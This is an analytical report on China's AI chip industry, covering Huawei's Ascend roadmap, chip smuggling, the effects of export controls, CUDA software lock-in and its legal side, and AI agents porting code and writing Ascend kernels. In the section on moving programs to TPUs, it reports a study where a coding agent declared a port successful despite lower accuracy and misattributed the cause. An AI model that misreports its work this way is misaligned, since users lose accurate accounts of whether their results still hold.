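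*В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (Открытые системы, 2026) reports that Huawei has brought one version of its next-generation Ascend 960 forward by nine months, to early 2027, and that each version should be about twice as powerful as its predecessor. Huawei also admitted that it cannot meet demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Epoch AI still expects Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027.

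In the longer term, Huawei hopes to rely on stacking two layers of logic, which would fit in more transistors without finer printing. It started with a phone processor in 2026 and plans the first stacked Ascend for 2030. Export controls don't cover most of the machines that bond the layers, which may be partly why Huawei chose stacking, though Chinese companies also have decades of experience in packaging.

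### Smuggled chips and the Chinese state

China can't make enough accelerators of its own, and smugglers have brought in more despite export controls. Epoch AI estimates that they smuggled in the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. Trade records are also consistent with smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

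The cases that reach court are small by comparison. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged nine people, including a manager at Nvidia, with illegally selling 130 servers containing B300 accelerators to Chinese customers. At the usual eight accelerators per server, the servers held about 1,000 chips.

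In November 2026 the New York Times reported that China's Ministry of State Security had made obtaining advanced chips a priority. According to The Hitavada's *China's spy agency made advanced AI chips priority* (2026), the ministry set up a working group under its head, Chen Yixin, that helps Chinese companies buy and smuggle chips and gathers intelligence on the industry. The newspaper cited serving and former officials in Asia, the United States and Europe, some of whom may want tighter controls. China called the espionage allegations "pure fabrication".

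Patents do almost nothing to stop chip smuggling, because somebody has already paid Nvidia for the chips and Chinese patent law allows imports of products that the patent owner has sold abroad. The smugglers are breaking export rules rather than intellectual property law. Smuggling gives China more computing power but not the ability to make more chips, although Chinese engineers can take apart a genuine B300.

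### Whether export controls slowed China or spurred it

People working on China's EUV project, who had no obvious reason to favour American policy, told Reuters that the controls had slowed China's progress towards self-sufficiency for years and limited Huawei's production of advanced chips. Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy in the Biden administration, argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei can't catch Nvidia and that the controls should stay. CSIS thinks that without them, Ascend chips might already be in widespread use.

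Opponents of the export controls argue that the restrictions gave Chinese chipmakers the customers they had lacked. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* found that over 90% of 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 were trained on Western hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent are now ordering from Huawei, which expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* says that China greatly increased its chip research and investment after the restrictions began. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones, to weaken its incentive to develop its own. Nvidia similarly argues that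 its absence from China helps its competitors.

The timing gives this argument some support, since the recruitment drive and the EUV project both date from about 2019, when the United States put Huawei on its Entity List and pressed the Netherlands to withhold ASML's machines. But China had set up a national chip fund in 2014 and had named chips as a priority in its industrial plans by 2015. It would have spent heavily on chips even without the US restrictions, though nobody knows how much less than it did.

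The disagreement is largely about whether China would ease its push to make its own chips if it could buy the ones it wanted. Recent events suggest that it wouldn't. The United States approved sales of Nvidia's H200 to ten large Chinese companies in May 2026, but Forkast reports that the deals stalled because Chinese regulators had not cleared them. China might have responded differently to such an offer in 2019, before it had seen how quickly the United States could cut off a company like Huawei.

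The controls probably both slowed China and boosted its investment in chips, but the evidence that they slowed it is stronger. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei on a known date because of a known rule, and SMIC still can't match the chips TSMC would have made. The boost to investment is harder to separate from earlier Chinese plans, and most of its benefits, such as a Chinese EUV machine, have yet to arrive.

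### What limited China at each layer

| Layer | Main limit | Effect of intellectual property rights | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | None that prevented a competitive 7-nanometre design | Little visible effect | Fairly strong: Huawei and Biren both had designs for TSMC to make |
| Design software and Arm licences | Export controls, which existing copies and licences softened | Small: customers were willing to pay | Moderate: nobody has tested a long halt for the whole industry |
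| 7-nanometre manufacturing | Denied etching, deposition and inspection machines, and know-how to raise yields | Did not stop SMIC | Moderate: yield figures come from anonymous sources |
| Manufacturing beyond about 5 nanometres | No EUV machines | No visible effect | Strong: ASML has sold none to China |
| EUV machines | Know-how in optics, and denied parts | Confidentiality agreements did not prevent recruitment | Moderate: few sources, but outside experts also see a long delay |
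| Memory | Supply of HBM | Did not stop CXMT from making DRAM | Fairly strong: separate estimates agree on the shortage |
| Finished foreign accelerators | Export controls, and recently China's own approvals | Almost none | Strong on the rules, weak on the number smuggled |

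## Software lock-in and Nvidia's CUDA

An Ascend chip is useful only if customers' programs run well on it. Most AI developers have written their programs for Nvidia's CUDA, which came out in 2007. The obstacles to leaving CUDA are partly legal, but mostly they are the engineering time required and the loss of speed.

### The layers of CUDA

CUDA's lowest layer is a programming language, C++ with some additions. A programmer writes a short routine called a kernel, and the GPU runs thousands of copies of it at once on different parts of the data. The copies work in groups that share a small, fast memory on the chip, and the programmer decides what to keep there.

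Nvidia's compiler turns a CUDA kernel into an intermediate code called PTX, which Nvidia's driver can then turn into instructions for a particular GPU. An old program can therefore usually run on a new Nvidia chip, but not on another company's.

Few AI developers write kernels themselves. Nvidia supplies libraries of prewritten kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices, and retunes them for each generation of chips. Developers mostly write in Python using a framework such as PyTorch, which calls the right library routine for each step. They can move to another chip by changing one word in the Python program, but only if someone has built all the underlying software for the new chip.

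Large models run on thousands of chips at once, so Nvidia also supplies a library, NCCL, that passes data between them. AMD's ROCm platform and Huawei's CANN platform each have their own version of every layer.

| Layer | Nvidia | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language for kernels | CUDA C++ | HIP | Ascend C |
| Compiler | nvcc | hipcc | CANN's compiler |
| Tuned libraries | cuBLAS, cuDNN | rocBLAS, MIOpen | CANN's operator libraries |
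| Link to PyTorch | Built into PyTorch | ROCm version of PyTorch | torch_npu |
| Data exchange between chips | NCCL | RCCL | HCCL |

### How a correct program can be slow

Matrix multiplication accounts for most of the arithmetic in a large language model. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion multiplications and additions. A hypothetical accelerator that does 500 trillion of these operations a second could finish in 0.27 milliseconds if its memory supplied data fast enough.

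The simplest kernel calculates each number in the answer separately, reading a whole row of one matrix and a whole column of the other each time. At two bytes per number, it reads 275 gigabytes in total, which takes 69 milliseconds if the memory supplies 4 terabytes a second. The answer is correct, but the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time.

A better kernel loads blocks of both matrices into the chip's fast memory and reuses each number many times. If it computes the result in tiles of 128 by 128 numbers, it reads 128 times less data, and the reading takes 0.54 milliseconds. With tiles of 256 by 256, reading takes 0.27 milliseconds and no longer slows the arithmetic. The best tile size depends on the speed of the chip's memory relative to its arithmetic and on the capacity of its fast memory. A tile that suits an Nvidia chip may be too large or too small for another company's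 chip.

Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *CANN Bench*, a test suite from Huawei, why kernels written for Nvidia chips don't transfer mechanically to Ascend. The Ascend 910B2 has separate units for matrix arithmetic, for other arithmetic and for moving data. The programmer has to keep them all busy at once while moving data through several small memories. Transfers are fastest when each row takes up a multiple of 512 bytes, or 256 two-byte numbers, so rows of 4,096 such numbers transfer faster than rows of 4,097. Gao and colleagues also calculated what would limit the speed of a perfect kernel in each of their 1,060 test cases. Moving data was the limit in 63% of them and matrix arithmetic in only 11%.

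Developers who use only standard operations may never notice these differences, because Huawei has already tuned its own library. Problems arise when a new model needs an operation that the library lacks or handles badly. Nvidia's users face the same problem, but they are more likely to find a fast kernel that somebody has already published.

### Copyright and Google v. Oracle

A rival can write its own versions of Nvidia's libraries without infringing copyright. It is less clear whether the rival may also reuse CUDA's interface, the names and formats that programs use to call those libraries. Reusing the interface would mean far fewer changes to existing programs. AMD's HIP follows CUDA's interface closely, often changing only the first few letters of a name.

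The main American precedent concerns Java, a programming language that Oracle owns. For its Android phone software, Google copied 11,500 lines of Java's declaring code, which lets programmers call ready-made routines by name. Google wrote its own implementing code, which carries out those routines, according to Haug Partners' *The Supreme Court says that Google’s use of Oracle’s copyrighted software*.

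In April 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled by six votes to two that Google's copying of Oracle's code was fair use, an exception to copyright. But the Court assumed without deciding that copyright covered the copied lines, as Ochoa points out in *U.S. Supreme Court Upholds Fair Use in Google-Oracle Software Battle*. The Congressional Research Service's *Google v. Oracle* (2021) describes the holding as relatively narrow.

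The ruling probably helps a company that imitates CUDA's interface and writes everything else itself. However, the Court relied partly on Google having built a new platform for smartphones. A chipmaker that copied CUDA's interface to sell AI accelerators would compete directly with Nvidia, so it could not make the same argument. The ruling also would not bind a Chinese court.

### Nvidia's licence and ZLUDA

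A translation layer goes further than a copied interface by converting programs already compiled for Nvidia's chips to run on other chips, so the user doesn't need the source code.

Nvidia's *EULA* (2026), the licence for CUDA, forbids users from reverse engineering the output of Nvidia's tools to translate it for "a non-NVIDIA platform". It also allows them to develop applications only for systems with Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia can end the licence immediately if a user violates its intellectual property rights, or if it decides to stop providing the software in the user's country. American law governs the contract, and disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, although Nvidia may seek urgent court orders anywhere.

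Users own the programs they write with CUDA and can rewrite their source code for another chip. The CUDA license's ban on translating compiled output doesn't prevent this. The license binds only those who accept it, though a chipmaker's customers have probably accepted it if they have ever used CUDA.

Nvidia's ban on translation layers appeared in the licence files installed with CUDA 11.6 but not in those for 11.4 or 11.5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia bans using translation layers for CUDA software*. The article suggested that the ban was aimed at a project called ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

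The programmer Andrzej Janik began ZLUDA to run CUDA programs on Intel graphics chips. AleksandarK reported in *AMD Develops ROCm-based Solution to Run Unmodified NVIDIA's CUDA Binaries* that AMD hired Janik in 2022 to adapt it. By 2024 it could run CUDA software on AMD's Radeon GPUs without changes to the source code. Since one contractor achieved this in two years, compatibility was technically feasible, although running a program is easier than running it at full speed.

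AMD then stopped funding the project, and Janik published the code after AMD approved the release by email. Later in 2024, AMD's lawyers decided that the email was not binding and asked Janik to take the code down. Tom's Hardware's *AMD asks developer to take down open source ZLUDA* connected the request with Nvidia's licence terms, which could have caused AMD legal trouble. Nvidia had not threatened Janik, who planned to rebuild ZLUDA from the code that predated AMD's involvement.

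If AMD dropped ZLUDA out of fear of Nvidia, the project lost two years of work to the licence without a lawsuit. But AMD also had a commercial reason to drop it, because a translator encourages developers to keep writing for CUDA, while AMD wants them to write for its own platform. No court is known to have ruled on whether the licence's ban on translation is enforceable. A Chinese chipmaker that sells only at home would have less to fear from the ban than AMD does.

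### What it takes to move a program

*Kaizen* (2026) reports that moving large scientific programs off CUDA by hand can take months. It also reports that the best of one group of specialised AI models was right 79% of the time when translating CUDA into OpenMP, a standard that works on several companies' chips.

AI projects are often easier to move to other chips because they use PyTorch. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, moved ten research projects from an Nvidia L4, a small data centre GPU, to a Google TPU. In eight projects, the main result of the original research still held, or the TPU at least matched what the original code did on the GPU. The typical project took the agent under two hours and cost $9.74 in AI model fees. People had to step in 2.4 times per project on average.

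Of the agent's 70 attempts, 53 failed, and 26 of those failures produced no error message. The most common cause was the software repeatedly recompiling the program or waiting for the main processor, which could make training tens of times slower while everything appeared to work.

Silent failures can also change the results. In a separate test, the agent moved one project to four TPU chips and reported success, but the model's accuracy was 84.89%, compared with 86.53% on the GPU and 85.6% for the older method that the project was meant to improve on. The likely cause was an unmodified library that limited the size of each chip's training corrections before averaging them instead of after. The agent attributed the drop to the TPU's less precise arithmetic, but the same program had worked correctly on a single TPU with the same arithmetic.

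Five of the nine projects that finished ran faster on the TPU and four ran slower. Speed depended heavily on the software connecting the program to the chip. In another test, training took 3.68 hours on the GPU, 2.44 hours on a TPU with Google's older link to PyTorch, and 1.98 hours on the same TPU with the newer link. The TPU was busy 11% of the time with the older link and 88% with the newer one. The two TPU setups also used different versions of PyTorch, which may account for some of the improvement.

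Sun and colleagues chose these projects because they looked feasible, and all of them fit on one chip. Google has also spent years connecting its TPUs to PyTorch, so moving a large model to Ascend should be harder. Still, the agent's low cost suggests that rewriting ordinary code is no longer a serious obstacle. Checking that the new version is correct and fast now takes more of the effort.

### AI agents that write Ascend kernels

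Writing new kernels is a harder test. Gao and colleagues cite one agent that raised the share of correct kernels on Ascend from 11% to 83%, and another that made 127 existing kernels about 1.19 times as fast on average. *AscendCraft* (2026) found that a significant fraction of its AI-written kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch's standard mode.

In *Beyond Scaling*, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Their agent wrote 53 kinds of kernel from descriptions, and the results were correct in 84.6% of the 1,060 test cases. But the kernels were usually much slower than those in Huawei's own library.

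| Kind of kernel | Average speed (Huawei's library = 1) |
|---|---|
| One simple operation | 0.66 |
| Several operations without matrix arithmetic | 0.087 |
| Matrix arithmetic with other operations | 0.034 |
| Complex combinations in one kernel | 0.018 |

In the third group, the agent's kernels took about 29 times as long as Huawei's. A developer would not use them in place of an existing library routine, but might need the agent for an operation that no library covers. The averages include only kernels with a recorded time, and each result comes from a single run. The agent used two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and the table shows the figures for GLM-5.2, which did better. A stronger model might narrow the gap considerably.

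AI agents may help CUDA programmers more than anyone else, because they were trained on so much CUDA code. An agent called CUDA-Agent passed 98.8% of the tasks in a benchmark for Nvidia chips. When Chen and colleagues applied its method to Ascend chips, it passed at most 14.7% of the cases and didn't fully complete any of the 53 kinds of kernel. The scarcity of public Ascend code probably explains part of the gap, but the results aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differed and the Ascend version used models without CUDA-Agent's special training.

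In a further experiment, the agent used its notes from Ascend to write kernels for a very different processor. The share of correct cases rose from 60.3% to 83.3%, but average speed fell by more than 60% among the cases that every version of the agent got right. The notes helped the agent write working code, but their guidance on making code fast was wrong for the new chip.

### Training and serving models on Ascend

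Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would open CANN's source code so that outsiders could read, fix and adapt it. The public CANN collection now includes Huawei's test suite for AI-written kernels, under a licence that Huawei wrote. Alibaba's chip unit made its own software open source in July 2026, following Huawei and Moore Threads (Cao, 2026, *Alibaba targets Nvidia’s dominant software ecosystem with open-source AI stack*).

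In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that the authorities had encouraged the Chinese AI company DeepSeek to train its models on Huawei's Ascend chips. DeepSeek ran into persistent technical problems, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. It still planned to use Ascend for inference (running a finished model for users). Inference is easier to move to new chips because engineers can tune a fixed set of kernels for one model, while training requires many chips to work together for weeks.

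On 30 September 2026 DeepSeek, working with Huawei, released Ascend libraries for calculation and for communication between chips, along with work on a system of 128 Ascend 950 chips, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools* (2026). The tools build on CANN, according to Uko's *DeepSeek and Huawei release open-source Ascend AI programming tools* (2026). DeepSeek also promoted TileLang, an open language for writing kernels, and called it simpler than CUDA. AsiaOne mentions no speed comparison with Nvidia. It reports that Huawei expected its systems to be widely used for training in 2027, which suggests that they were not yet widely used for this in 2026.

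On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to serve its models. It runs on both Nvidia's Blackwell chips and the Ascend 950, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times. DeepSeek says that Ascend chips already handle a large volume of user requests for one of its models, and that each chip earns 118 yuan, or $17.60, an hour at off-peak prices. At that rate, a chip in constant use would take about 47 days to bring in $20,000, the amount Epoch AI assumes it costs, before electricity and other expenses.

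Revenue is a poor measure of the software's quality, though, because it depends on what DeepSeek charges. It would be more useful to run the same model on Nvidia's and Huawei's chips and compare the cost per answer. Even so, a company that serves many users on Ascend chips is using them for more than demonstrations.

### What a government can order

China's government can order its agencies to buy Ascend chips, and it can pay programmers to move software to them. Some of that work benefits many companies. Once Huawei has a fast matrix multiplication routine, every customer can use it, and DeepSeek's free software saves smaller companies from starting from scratch. A state can pay for this shared work even if no single company would.

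The Chinese government can't make programs run fast by decree. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million accelerators in 2026. If poor software wasted a tenth of their speed, China would lose the equivalent of 150,000 chips. A company that can buy from Nvidia could make up for slow software by buying more hardware, but China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) makes this harder.

Engineering time is also scarce. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 field study of serving large models on Ascend, which found that patching, tuning and operating the system cost more than buying the hardware. A chip subsidy therefore covers the smaller part of the total cost.

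Moving software off CUDA burdens some users more than others. A company that serves one popular model to millions of people can spend months tuning a few dozen kernels and earn the money back. A research group that tries a new idea every week would have to keep porting new code, and might not notice when a port had changed its results. Of the 148 research projects that Sun and colleagues collected, only seven came with tests written by their authors.

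China's software work is also split among many chipmakers. SenseTime, a Chinese AI company, said that more than ten of them supported its latest model from the day of its release. If each chipmaker has its own software, developers have to tune the same operation more than ten times. A shared language such as TileLang could reduce the rewriting, but the best way to divide data into tiles would still differ from chip to chip.

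Chinese programmers are better placed than the Soviet engineers who copied IBM's computers. PyTorch and much of the other AI software above the kernels are open source, so Chinese programmers can lawfully adapt the code and ask its developers for help. China's reliance on CUDA therefore seems to make each Chinese chip less useful rather than prevent its use. This disadvantage should shrink as more customers use Ascend chips and report faults.

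### The case for selling Nvidia chips to China

Supporters of selling Nvidia chips to China want switching away from CUDA to remain difficult. They argue that if Chinese companies can buy good Nvidia chips, most will keep writing software for CUDA. Huawei will then have fewer customers to find faults in CANN, its alternative to CUDA, and less money to fix them, and universities will keep teaching CUDA. China would still depend on Nvidia, so the United States could threaten to cut off its supply. Nvidia has made a similar argument.

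The timing of the Chinese software releases fits this argument. Huawei, Moore Threads, Alibaba and DeepSeek all opened their software after the United States restricted Nvidia's best chips. Liu Dingding, an industry analyst, told Chu that the restrictions had led many Chinese companies to rethink how they run their models. But China had planned to replace foreign chips before the restrictions, so the companies might have done much of this work anyway.

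Opponents reply that sales would give China the computing power that the controls are meant to deny it. The H200 has the same rated arithmetic speed as the H100, so 440,000 of them would add half as much computing power as Huawei's total output in 2026. China would have that power immediately, while any delay to CANN would be uncertain and come later.

The threat to cut China off would also be weaker than it sounds. Nvidia could stop licensing CUDA in China, but installed copies would keep working if users ignored the licence, much as Huawei kept using old design software. The United States could withhold new chips and updates, but China would keep the chips already sold to it. Companies can also prepare for a cut-off. DeepInfer already supports both Nvidia and Ascend chips, so DeepSeek can use Nvidia hardware when it is available without giving up on Ascend.

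Selling Nvidia chips to China would preserve its dependence on Nvidia only if Chinese companies preferred the chips strongly enough to neglect the alternatives and their government let them. The second condition already looks doubtful after the stalled H200 deals. Renting out the chips in data centres outside China would preserve more leverage than selling them, because the owner could end access at any time, though Chinese developers could still train models on them until then.
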